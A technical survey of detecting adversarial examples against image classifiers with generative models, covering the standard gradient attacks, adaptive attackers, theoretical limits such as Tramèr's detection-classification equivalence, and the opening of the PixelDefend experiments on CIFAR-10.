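# Detecting adversarial examples against a classifier with a generative model trained on the same data

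## The question, the models and the measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, gives it the wrong label. The input is usually an image. For example, an attacker might add a faint pattern of noise to a picture of a cat so that people still see a cat but the classifier labels it a frog, often with high confidence. Some defences try to make the classifier harder to fool, while others leave it unchanged and add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs.

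A generative model trained on the same data as a classifier can be used to detect adversarial examples against it. The generative model learns how the data are distributed, whereas the classifier only learns to separate the classes. The generative model should therefore assign an adversarial image a low probability or reconstruct it poorly, and a threshold on either quantity can be used to flag the image. Building the detector requires no examples of attacks, so in principle it should work as well on new attacks as on known ones.

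### The question

A classifier f and a generative model g are trained on the same images. An attacker takes a clean image x with true label y, uses f to compute a perturbation δ, and submits x′ = x + δ. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ, usually by requiring that no pixel change by more than ε. A generative detector uses g to compute a score for x′ and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The question is how often the detector flags perturbed images, how often it flags clean ones, and whether these rates hold when the attacker also takes g into account.

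In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) ran a nearly pure form of the experiment. They trained the generative model g only on clean images and gave it no information about the attacks or the classifier under attack.

The case for g rests on p(x), the probability of meeting a given image at all, which f does not estimate. As a classifier, f estimates only p(y | x), the probability of each label given the image. Santhanam and Grnarova (2018), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, show the effect of this with two round clouds of points centred at (3, 3) and (−3, −3), each with variance 1. Their classifier learned a boundary between the clouds and gave confident labels in regions that contained no training points. Even a perfect classifier would do this. If the clouds are equally common, the odds in favour of the nearer cloud rise from e³⁶ to 1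 at its centre to e¹²⁰ to 1 at (10, 10), although the cloud's density there is only e⁻⁴⁹ of its peak.

Unlike this example, which is far from real images, adversarial images lie very close to them. We need argument and experiment to determine whether g also gives adversarial images a low density.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from tests on four public collections of small images, each with ten classes. The budgets in the table are from *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) by Qin, Frosst and colleagues, and assume pixel values between 0 and 1.

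| Dataset | Content | Size and colour | Training / test images | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey | 60,000 / 10,000 | 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | items of clothing | 28 × 28, grey | 60,000 / 10,000 | 0.1 |
| SVHN | house numbers in street photographs | 32 × 32, colour | 73,257 / 26,032 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 32 × 32, colour | 50,000 / 10,000 | 8/255 (about 0.03) |

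A grey image consists of 784 numbers and a colour image of 3,072. Many papers give ε on the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary image files, where 0.3 becomes about 77 and 0.1 becomes about 26.

Perturbations as large as the MNIST budget allows would be obvious on a photograph. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that people can easily read MNIST digits with perturbations of 0.25, because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper. This lack of grey probably also makes adversarial examples easier to detect, since grey speckle on blank paper is unlike anything in the training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) warns against evaluating a defence on MNIST alone, because its security properties seem to differ from those of CIFAR-10.

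### Four kinds of generative model

**Autoregressive models** predict an image one value at a time. PixelCNN, the usual example in this literature, goes through the pixels row by row, and at each one a neural network gives a probability to every possible value on the basis of the pixels before it. The product of these conditional probabilities is the probability of the whole image:

p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

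PixelCNN gives each image a density score that can be computed exactly. Researchers usually report it in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower score means a more probable image. A model that treated all 256 levels of each value as equally likely would score 8. The PixelCNN used in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) scores 3.02 on the CIFAR-10 test images. Small differences in score correspond to large differences in probability. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a rise of 0.1 bits per dimension makes an image about 2³⁰⁷ times less probable.

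**Variational autoencoders** (VAEs) consist of two networks. The encoder compresses an image x into a distribution q(z | x) over short codes z, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation E is taken over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution, and this part of the bound is higher when the decoder rebuilds x more accurately. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. Subtracting it keeps the codes close to a simple fixed distribution p(z), normally a Gaussian. A VAE can supply both the bound, as a stand-in for density, and a reconstruction error, which is the distance between x and the decoder's version of x. Reconstruction error is used in the hope that a decoder trained only on clean digits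 will rebuild the digit without the adversarial noise, so that the noise shows up in the difference.

**Generative adversarial networks** (GANs) owe the word "adversarial" to the way they learn, and have no necessary connection with attacks. A generator G turns random codes into images. A discriminator D gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for being real, and the two networks train against each other:

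min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

A GAN does not supply a density p(x). A detector can instead use the discriminator's score D(x), or it can search for the code z whose generated image G(z) is closest to x and use the distance between them as a reconstruction error. D(x) is an imperfect substitute for p(x). D is itself a classifier, and in the two-cloud example Santhanam and Grnarova found that it also gives high scores in places with no data. In theory, if the generator matched the data perfectly, D would give a score of ½ everywhere. Santhanam and Grnarova also propose setting the detection threshold from the average score of adversarial examples made with any convenient attack, so their detector uses attack examples even though the GAN is trained without them.

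**Diffusion models** learn to remove noise. During training, a fixed procedure mixes each image with Gaussian noise at many strengths, from barely visible to total, and a network learns to estimate the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. For detection, one can add a moderate amount of noise to x, let the model remove it, and measure the distance between the result and x. A suitably weighted sum of the network's errors also gives a bound on the density. The network's noise estimate, negated and divided by the noise level, approximates the "score function", the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images, which points in the direction that increases that density fastest.

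### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step. Let L(x, y) be the classifier's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The attack computes how the loss responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute FGSM's success to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. In a linear unit with n inputs whose weights have average size m, a perturbation of size ε per input that matches the sign of every weight shifts the output by εmn. For MNIST, where n = 784, this is 196m at ε = 0.25. If the weights all have size m, random noise of the same size per pixel typically shifts the output by only about 7m, because most of it cancels out. At ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error of a simple softmax classifier on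 MNIST to 99.9%, and that of a stronger "maxout" network to 89.4%. The perturbation is effective because it aligns with f, and the calculation does not involve g.

The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the step with a smaller step size α. After each step it clips the result so that no pixel strays more than ε from the original:

x′ₖ₊₁ = Clip[x′ₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x′ₖ, y))], starting from x′₀ = x

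Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually means BIM started from a random point within the budget, as Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) describe it in their survey *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*. Song and colleagues treat BIM and PGD as one method. Two papers that report results against BIM may have used attacks of quite different strength, because the number of steps varies widely. At a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, the rule that Song and colleagues follow gives ten steps of BIM. Qin and colleagues ran 1,000 steps on MNIST, 500 on Fashion-MNIST and 200 on SVHN to make sure that the attack had converged.

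The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) looks for the smallest perturbation that works. In the version that Carlini and Wagner use to test detectors, it minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

Here t is the wrong label that the attacker wants, and Z(x′)ᵢ is the classifier's raw output for label i before it converts outputs into probabilities. The left-hand term keeps the image close to the original in Euclidean distance. The other term falls as the output for t rises relative to the highest output for any other label, until it exceeds that output by κ. A search over the constant c balances the two terms. With κ = 0, the attack produces an image that the classifier only just mislabels, which tends to leave little noise for a detector to find. A larger κ makes the classifier more confident in the wrong label but requires a larger change to the image. CW has no fixed limit on the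 change to each pixel, so Song and colleagues clip its output to ε to make it comparable with the other attacks.

The formula above describes a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label and is easier to carry out.

### What the attacker knows

Results for generative detectors depend heavily on whether the attacker knows that the detector exists. An oblivious attack targets only the classifier. Carlini and Wagner call the attacker in this case a zero-knowledge adversary, and they regard detecting such attacks as the minimum for any defence. An adaptive attack tries to fool the classifier and pass the detector at once. The attacker in this case, a perfect-knowledge adversary, has the detector's parameters and can use them to compute gradients through the detector.

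Carlini and Wagner also consider a limited-knowledge adversary, who knows the type of detector and its training method but does not have the trained model. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data and attacks it, relying on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to work on another.

The terms "white-box" and "black-box" can mislead because they often describe access only to the classifier f. The attacks in *PixelDefend*'s detection tests are white-box because the attacker has all of f's weights, but they are still oblivious because they do not use PixelCNN.

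An adaptive attack on a density threshold needs only a small change to the objective. Uesato and colleagues write J(x′) for the margin by which the classifier prefers the true label, which becomes negative once the classifier is wrong, and minimise

J(x′) − λ · log p(x′)

within the usual budget, where p is the density under g and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to looking probable. PGD then runs as before. The same recipe works for a reconstruction error or a discriminator score, provided the attacker can get useful gradients from it. Carlini and Wagner found the exact form of this loss to be critical: the immediately obvious choice often made a defence look much stronger than it was.

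A detector's performance against any particular attack is an optimistic estimate of its performance against the best possible attack. Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between its loss on the worst inputs within the perturbation budget and its loss on the inputs the attack finds. Nobody can compute this gap exactly, but a stronger attack can give a lower bound on it.

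### Detectors that use the classifier

Surveys commonly sort detectors by their training data. Aldahdooh and colleagues call a detector supervised if it learns from both adversarial examples and clean inputs, and unsupervised if it learns from clean inputs only. *NeuroTrace* (2026) notes that supervised detectors may generalise poorly to attacks outside their training set. All the generative detectors that strictly fit the question are unsupervised.

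The label "unsupervised" also covers detectors that depend on the classifier. Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, call their detector unsupervised because it needs no attack examples, yet it consists of small networks attached to the inner layers of the classifier it protects. The unsupervised detectors that *NeuroTrace* cites likewise check the classifier's hidden layers for inconsistencies. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring independence from both the attack and the classifier. A density threshold on PixelCNN also meets that standard, because replacing the classifier f requires no change to the generative model g.

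Several detectors based on reconstruction fall in between. Qin and colleagues reconstruct the input from the classifier's internal representation of the class it predicted. Suppose an attacker has altered an image of a 3 so that the classifier labels it an 8. A reconstruction of the image as an 8 will resemble the input poorly, even if the input is a plausible digit. This class-conditional test checks whether the image fits its label, whereas p(x) concerns only whether the image fits the data. The extra information comes from f, so this detector's success is weaker evidence about what g could do alone. Qin and colleagues also built a version without the class information, so one can measure how much the label contributes.

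Aldahdooh and colleagues describe two tests in MagNet, a defence built on autoencoders. One thresholds the reconstruction error and needs no classifier. The other compares the classifier's outputs for the input and its reconstruction.

### How to count successes and false alarms

The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. The builder can set it in advance by choosing the threshold on clean data. Qin and colleagues, for instance, set the threshold at the 95th percentile of reconstruction errors on clean validation images, which gives a false positive rate of 5% on those images.

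The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only the attacked images that fool the classifier, but not every paper does. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. This single number is convenient, but it averages over all false positive rates, including rates too high for any real system.

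Qin and colleagues prefer the undetected rate, the share of all attacked inputs that both fool the classifier and pass the detector. For N attacked images, with d the reconstruction error and θ the threshold, the untargeted version is

undetected rate = (number of images with f(x′) ≠ y and d(x′) ≤ θ) / N

Their reason is that an attack that fails to change the label does no harm and does not need catching. Suppose someone attacks 1,000 images, 600 of them fool the classifier, and the detector flags 540 of those 600. The detection rate is 90% and the undetected rate is 6%. Now suppose only 60 of the 1,000 fool a more robust classifier, and the detector misses them all. The detection rate is zero, but the undetected rate is still 6%. The undetected rate therefore measures the harm that gets past the classifier and the detector together.

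None of these measures reflects how common attacks are, which affects how useful an alarm is. If 10 of a system's 10,000 inputs are adversarial, a detector that catches every attack at a false positive rate of 5% also flags about 500 of the 9,990 clean inputs, so roughly 98% of its alarms are false. At a false positive rate of 1%, it still raises about 100 false alarms. The rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for the number of false alarms to equal the 10 attacks caught. Qin and colleagues note that the best threshold depends on the probability that someone attacks the system, which the builder of a detector seldom knows.

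## Theoretical arguments for and against detection by density

The argument for detecting adversarial examples by their density has four premises:

1. Training images fill only a thin region of the space of possible images.
2. Training does not constrain the classifier outside that region.
3. Attacks move images out of the region.
4. A density model trained on the same images gives low scores outside the region.

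If all four hold, a threshold on the density score catches attacks of any kind.

The data plausibly occupy a thin region of pixel space. A 28 × 28 grey image with 256 levels per pixel can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms, and nearly all of them look like static. Handwritten digits vary in only a few ways, such as slant and stroke thickness. Researchers therefore picture the data as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, call the difference in dimension between the space and the manifold the codimension. If ten numbers are enough to describe a digit, the codimension of MNIST is 774. A high codimension leaves many directions off the manifold, and a classifier can be correct at every point on the manifold but still misclassify points just off it.

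The third premise is often called the off-manifold hypothesis. Song and colleagues use it to explain why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. They argue that adversarial images come from a part of the space where training data are sparse. This is a case of covariate shift, in which test inputs follow a different distribution from training inputs. Classifiers trained on the same dataset lack examples from the same places, so they all tend to fail there.

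Song and colleagues found that random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation also lowers an image's likelihood but reduces the classifier's accuracy less. Low density alone therefore does not make a classifier fail. They attribute the difference to an inductive bias that many neural networks share. A low density score indicates noise in general, so a detector that thresholds it will also flag harmless noise, for example from a poor camera.

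The fourth premise has some support. Probabilities must sum to 1, so a model that puts most of its probability on the training region has little left for the rest of the space. But this only limits the average score outside the region, and particular points there can still score highly. Density models do give high scores to some natural images from other datasets. A GAN's discriminator also scores some empty regions highly, as in the two-cloud example, but Santhanam and Grnarova argue that this does no harm as long as common attacks do not land there. Their argument is reasonable for an attacker who ignores the detector, but an attacker who knows about it can aim for those regions.

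### A worked example with Gaussian pixels

A simple model shows how large a perturbation must be before a density score reveals it. Suppose that the 784 pixels of a clean image are independent draws from Gaussians, where pixel i has mean μᵢ and every pixel has standard deviation σ. Suppose also that the generative model has learned this distribution perfectly. Then

log p(x) = −(1/2σ²) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)² + constant

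Log-densities computed with natural logarithms are measured in nats, and an image that scores one nat lower is e times less probable. The log-densities of clean images have a standard deviation of √(784/2) ≈ 19.8 nats, so a perturbation has to change the log-density enough to stand out from this spread.

If an attacker shifts every pixel by aσ, with signs unrelated to the image, the expected log-density falls by 784a²/2. Shifting every pixel toward its mean by the same amount changes the expected log-density by 784(a√(2/π) − a²/2), which is positive for small a. The last column of the table assumes a threshold that flags 5% of clean images.

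| Change to every pixel | Change in expected log-density | In standard deviations of clean scores | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ/2, signs unrelated to the image | −98 nats | −5.0 | over 99% |
| σ/10, signs unrelated to the image | −3.9 nats | −0.2 | about 7% |
| σ/2, toward the pixel's mean | +215 nats | +10.8 | almost none |

The drop in score is proportional to the square of the perturbation, so a perturbation one fifth as large produces one twenty-fifth of the drop. At σ/10, the detector does barely better than flagging images at random. Detection improves only slowly with more pixels. If each of n pixel values is perturbed by aσ, the drop is a²√(n/2) standard deviations of the clean scores, so an image with 3,072 values perturbed by σ/10 would lose only 0.4 standard deviations.

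Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, which helps the detector because a good model can predict each pixel far more precisely than σ. If the model can predict each pixel to within σ/5 from the pixels before it, a random perturbation of σ/10 is half of the remaining uncertainty, and the expected drop is again at least 98 nats. This is a reason to expect more from an autoregressive model such as PixelCNN than from a model that treats pixels separately. It also suggests that smooth perturbations, which preserve the similarity between neighbours, will be harder to detect than speckle.

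The first two rows of the table apply to an oblivious attacker. The signs of this attacker's perturbation have no particular relation to the density, so detection depends mainly on the size of the budget. An adaptive attacker can also choose the perturbation's direction. The perturbation in the last row is as large as the one in the first, but it makes the image far more probable.

An attacker can often fool a classifier while moving an image toward the mean, although moving toward the mean is not enough by itself. Take a linear classifier whose weights all have the same size. For about half of the pixels, the FGSM step also points toward the mean. An attacker who moves only those 392 pixels by σ/2 keeps half of the effect on the classifier's output and raises the log-density by about 107 nats. Moving about 205 of the other pixels as well returns the log-density to its starting value and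 keeps about three quarters of the full effect. A second threshold that flags images with unusually high density would therefore not help.

This calculation favours the attacker because the model has so little structure. With real images, the attacker needs a point close to x that the classifier mislabels and to which a good density model assigns high density. Whether such points exist depends on the data and the classifier.

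### Errors among equally probable points

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, studies a dataset in which such points exist. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point belongs to. All points on the same sphere are equally probable, so the density is known exactly.

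They trained a neural network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, rescaling the point after each step so that it stayed on its own sphere, and still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

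Some adversarial examples have exactly the same density as the clean points they started from. Even a density-based detector that knew p(x) exactly would flag them no more often than clean points. Lying off the data manifold therefore cannot explain all adversarial examples.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a bound that applies to any classifier on this dataset. If the classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, where p is at least one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

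Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The reason is geometric. Among all error sets that cover a given share of the sphere, the one that stays farthest from the other points on average is a cap around a pole. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so even a cap that covers 1% of the surface must reach almost that far. For n = 500, the formula gives a distance of 0.10 at an error rate of 1%. At an error rate of one in ten million, it still gives only 0.23.

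On this dataset, most errors are close to correctly classified points, whether or not anyone searched for them. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that no characteristic can identify adversarial examples as the product of tampering.

"Adversarial Spheres" is more cautious about real images. In its sphere experiment, the attack found no errors when the network was trained on data with fewer than 100 dimensions. Its bound on the average distance to the nearest error also applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and one of the simpler networks learned a perfect boundary from unlimited training data. For MNIST, the paper constructs a hypothetical error set that covers 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a random image. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of MNIST would therefore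 allow a far more robust classifier, and the bound does not explain why this one is vulnerable. The spheres show that adversarial examples can lie within the data, but we need evidence from images to know where the examples found by standard attacks usually lie.

### Where attacks on images go

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) directly measured how far adversarial images lie from the data manifold. They created a dataset called FONTS, which consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces with random shifts, shears, scalings and rotations. A known program draws every letter, so the manifold is known exactly. They attacked classifiers by changing each pixel by up to 0.3, then searched for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial image.

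The point on the manifold closest to the adversarial example was almost always the original image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the perturbation, which means the attack had moved almost at right angles to the manifold. The same pattern appeared on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, where the manifold near each image was approximated by the image's 50 nearest neighbours.

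One argument for detection by density is that gradient-based attacks move an image x off the manifold of realistic images. A well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero for all realistic images near x. If the loss is constant along the manifold, its gradient has no component along the manifold and must point straight out of it.

Stutz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples on the manifold. They trained a separate generative model, a VAE-GAN, for each class. They encoded an image as a short code, then searched for a small change to the code that made the decoded image fool the classifier. This was much harder than an ordinary attack, but it worked. The changes were also meaningful. For example, an 8 lost its tail, and a pullover lost its collar.

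As they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the classifiers' test error fell and so did the success rate of attacks on the manifold, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They conclude that adversarial examples on the manifold are generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake a classifier makes on some clean test images.

The results on spheres and on letters are compatible. Points that the classifier mislabels can exist both on the manifold and off it, and an attack that follows the classifier's gradient usually finds the ones off it because they are easier to reach. Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the spheres because they forced their attack to stay on them. The off-manifold hypothesis therefore describes fairly well what oblivious attacks do to images, but not everything an attacker could do. An adaptive attacker can use the generative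 model to find points on the manifold, much as Stutz and colleagues did with theirs.

Detecting a departure from the manifold is also harder than measuring one in an experiment. On EMNIST, Stutz and colleagues computed the distance using both the adversarial image and the clean original, and they point out that this result cannot be used for detection, because a detector receives only the altered image. They also argue that adversarial examples have zero probability under the true distribution, since some background pixels in EMNIST never vary in clean data. But harmless noise in those pixels would also have zero probability, and the argument does not apply to photographs, which have no such pixels.

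### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

A different challenge to the argument comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They claim that adversarial perturbations exploit real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function h that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

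E[y · h(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[min over δ of y · h(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust. An example would be a faint texture that appears mostly in pictures of frogs and that a tiny perturbation can add or remove. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any predictive feature, whether or not people can see it.

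To test this, Ilyas and colleagues chose a random new class for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like ordinary pictures with random labels. A new classifier trained on this dataset correctly classified 63.3% of the unmodified test images, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original data and 10% for random guessing.

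In a second version, the new class followed a fixed rule, so the visible content of the images consistently pointed to the wrong class. The new classifier still reached 43.7% accuracy. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the class of clean images.

Another explanation of transfer is that two classifiers trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes those features fools both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a dataset perturbed against a ResNet-50. Adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 transferred most often to the architectures that learned the most from this dataset. Covariate shift does not obviously predict this relationship.

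If Song and colleagues are right, the perturbed image is unlike anything in the training data, so its density under a generative model should be low enough to detect. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the perturbation adds a feature that is common in the training data, and the model may have learned to assign high density to images that contain it. An image of a cat with the hidden texture of a frog would then be unusual only in combining the two.

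A good density model should give a lower score to an image that combines the visible features of one class with the hidden features of another, but the drop can be small. Suppose that images have 784 independent Gaussian features, each measured in units of its own standard deviation, and that two of them differ between cats and frogs. A visible feature has a mean of +3 for cats and −3 for frogs. A hidden feature has a mean of +4 for cats and −4 for frogs, and its standard deviation corresponds to such a small change in pixel values that the attacker can move it from +4 to −4 within the budget.

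After this change to a typical cat, the best possible classifier for these data favours "frog" by e¹⁴ to 1. The image is now a normal frog except for its visible feature, which is 6 standard deviations from the mean for frogs. This lowers the log-density by 6²/2 = 18 nats. Since the scores of clean images have a standard deviation of 19.8 nats, a threshold that flags 5% of them would catch only about a quarter of the attacked images. Anyone who looks at the visible feature can easily see that it conflicts with the other one, but the density score adds this conflict to the ordinary variation of hundreds of other features.

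The example also shows that researchers sometimes define "adversarial example" differently. Stutz and colleagues require that the original label of an adversarial example on the manifold still be the most probable one under the true data distribution. The altered cat fails this requirement because "frog" is more probable under that distribution. A person would still call it a cat, though, and the person's label is the one that matters for security.

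Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for two Gaussian classes. They trace vulnerability to a mismatch between Euclidean distance, which limits the attacker, and Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change relative to how much the data vary in that direction. A small step in a direction of low variance can have a large effect on the classifier. Such a step usually also lowers the density a lot, which helps a detector. But if the step ends near the other class's mean, as in the example, the density falls much less.

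There is evidence against a purely feature-based account. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features and from which a classifier cannot learn anything useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are real, useful features, because researchers extract them from supervised models. A generative model learns without trying to predict labels, so it might not learn non-robust features if they are useful only to supervised classifiers. It could then treat the perturbations as noise, though only tests on trained generative models can settle this.

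### Robust detection implies robust classification

The arguments so far depend on what the data look like. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved a result that applies to any dataset and any detector, generative or otherwise.

A classifier and a detector together form a system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects every other input within ε of x or gives it the same label as x. Tramèr shows that any system that is robust on some share of images at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust on at least the same share at distance ε/2.

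The new classifier works as follows on an input x′:

1. Run the original system. If it outputs a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x′, search for an input within ε/2 of x′ that it accepts, and output that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

To see why this works, suppose that the original system is robust on x at distance ε and that an attacker submits some x′ within ε/2 of x. If the system accepts x′, its label is right, since x′ is within ε of x. If it rejects x′, the search for an accepted input within ε/2 of x′ must succeed, because x is one such input. Any input the search finds is within ε of x by the triangle inequality, so its label is right too.

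Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

With a density detector, the new classifier closely resembles purification. The detector rejects an image whose density is too low, while the new classifier looks nearby for an image with a high enough density and labels that one instead. Song and colleagues purify an image by looking for the most probable image within a fixed distance. If the detector accepts x, and x′ is within ε/2 of x, then the most probable image within ε/2 of x′ is at least as probable as x, so the detector accepts it too. Therefore, if a density threshold could withstand every attack at distance ε, purification with a perfect search would withstand every attack at ε/2. However, Song and colleagues found exact maximisation intractable and used a greedy approximation.

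Researchers can use the theorem to check whether a detection claim is plausible. Suppose that a CIFAR-10 classifier errs on 5% of clean images, and that a detector flags 5% of clean images and misses 5% of attacks with a budget of 8/255. At worst, these failures all affect different images, so the system is robust on at least 85% of images. If the 5% miss rate held for the best possible attack, the theorem would imply that a classifier with 85% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. When Tramèr wrote, the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%.

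Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that the reported results of 12 implied a classifier far better than the best one known. One detector's results implied 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. The 14 included a method by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma based on generative classifiers. Its results implied at least 80% robust accuracy at 13/255, where the best classifier reached 44%.

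Most of these papers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated the results as estimates of performance against the worst attack. The comparison suggests that these estimates were too optimistic, but not that the detectors failed on the attacks they were tested against.

The theorem concerns the best possible attack, so it doesn't limit how well a density threshold can detect oblivious ones. It also allows a detector to be robust at up to twice the perturbation budget of a classifier. Tramèr proves conversely that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, which rejects any input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. Certified results fit this closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considers had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

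Another gap is that, for a neural network, the search in step 2 is generally intractable, so an efficient robust detector could exist even if no efficient robust classifier did. Tramèr doubts that this gap matters much, because the construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and the evidence suggests that lack of data limits today's robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. Finally, the proof needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. It does not cover adversarial patches, where the attacker can change a block of adjacent pixels as much as they like, because the usual measure of a patch's size violates that inequality.

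### Later theory

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies detection without any perturbation budget and defines a defence as a game. The defender trains a classifier with a low error rate and shows it to the attacker, who replies with a batch of inputs. The defender must accept batches that come from the data distribution and flag any batch on which the classifier's error is more than seven times the permitted rate. To win, the attacker needs inputs that fool the classifier and that the defender cannot distinguish from real data. This game is close to density detection, except that the defender may use any efficient test and can examine many inputs together.

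*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* shows that every classification task allows at least one of three things: a defence of this kind, a watermark, or a transferable attack, which produces inputs that fool the classifier and pass as natural. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) shows that every task allows either an attack or a defence, using a slightly different definition of a defence. It also constructs a task that allows a transferable attack, assuming that secure public-key encryption exists, and shows how to turn any classification task into one that does too. If the assumption holds, no efficient method of detection can work for every task, however good its generative model. However, the tasks in these proofs are artificial, and the results do not establish whether recognising house numbers or clothing allows a transferable attack.

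Some detectors now have guarantees, but these can come from the classifier instead of a density model. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a system that refuses suspicious inputs and passes them to a fallback such as human review. It uses the classifier's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change with the input. If the top label's score exceeds the others by a large enough margin, no perturbation within a declared Euclidean distance can change the label. The formal guarantee covers only the inputs that the system can certify. For standard pre-trained networks, where the global Lipschitz constant is unavailable, the evidence that the detectors reject attacks is empirical.

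## Experiments that threshold a density or discriminator score

Theory does not settle whether a trained density model gives low scores to the images that standard attacks produce. Researchers have tested this mainly with oblivious attacks. They usually take the score from PixelCNN or a GAN discriminator, and a few have tried other density models.

### The PixelCNN test on CIFAR-10

Song and colleagues trained PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images. They attacked a ResNet classifier that had 92% accuracy on clean test images, using FGSM, BIM, CW and DeepFool. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the classifier with a linear function and moves the image to the nearest boundary of that approximation. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. As a control, they added a random whole number from −8 to 8 to each pixel value.

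Their test ranks the density of an input x′ among the densities of N training images:

p-value = (1 + number of training images no more probable than x′) / (N + 1)

If 499 of the 50,000 training images are no more probable than x′, the p-value is 500/50,001, or about 0.01. Clean images should get a p-value this low about 1% of the time. A detector that flags inputs with a p-value below 0.05 should have a false positive rate of about 5%.

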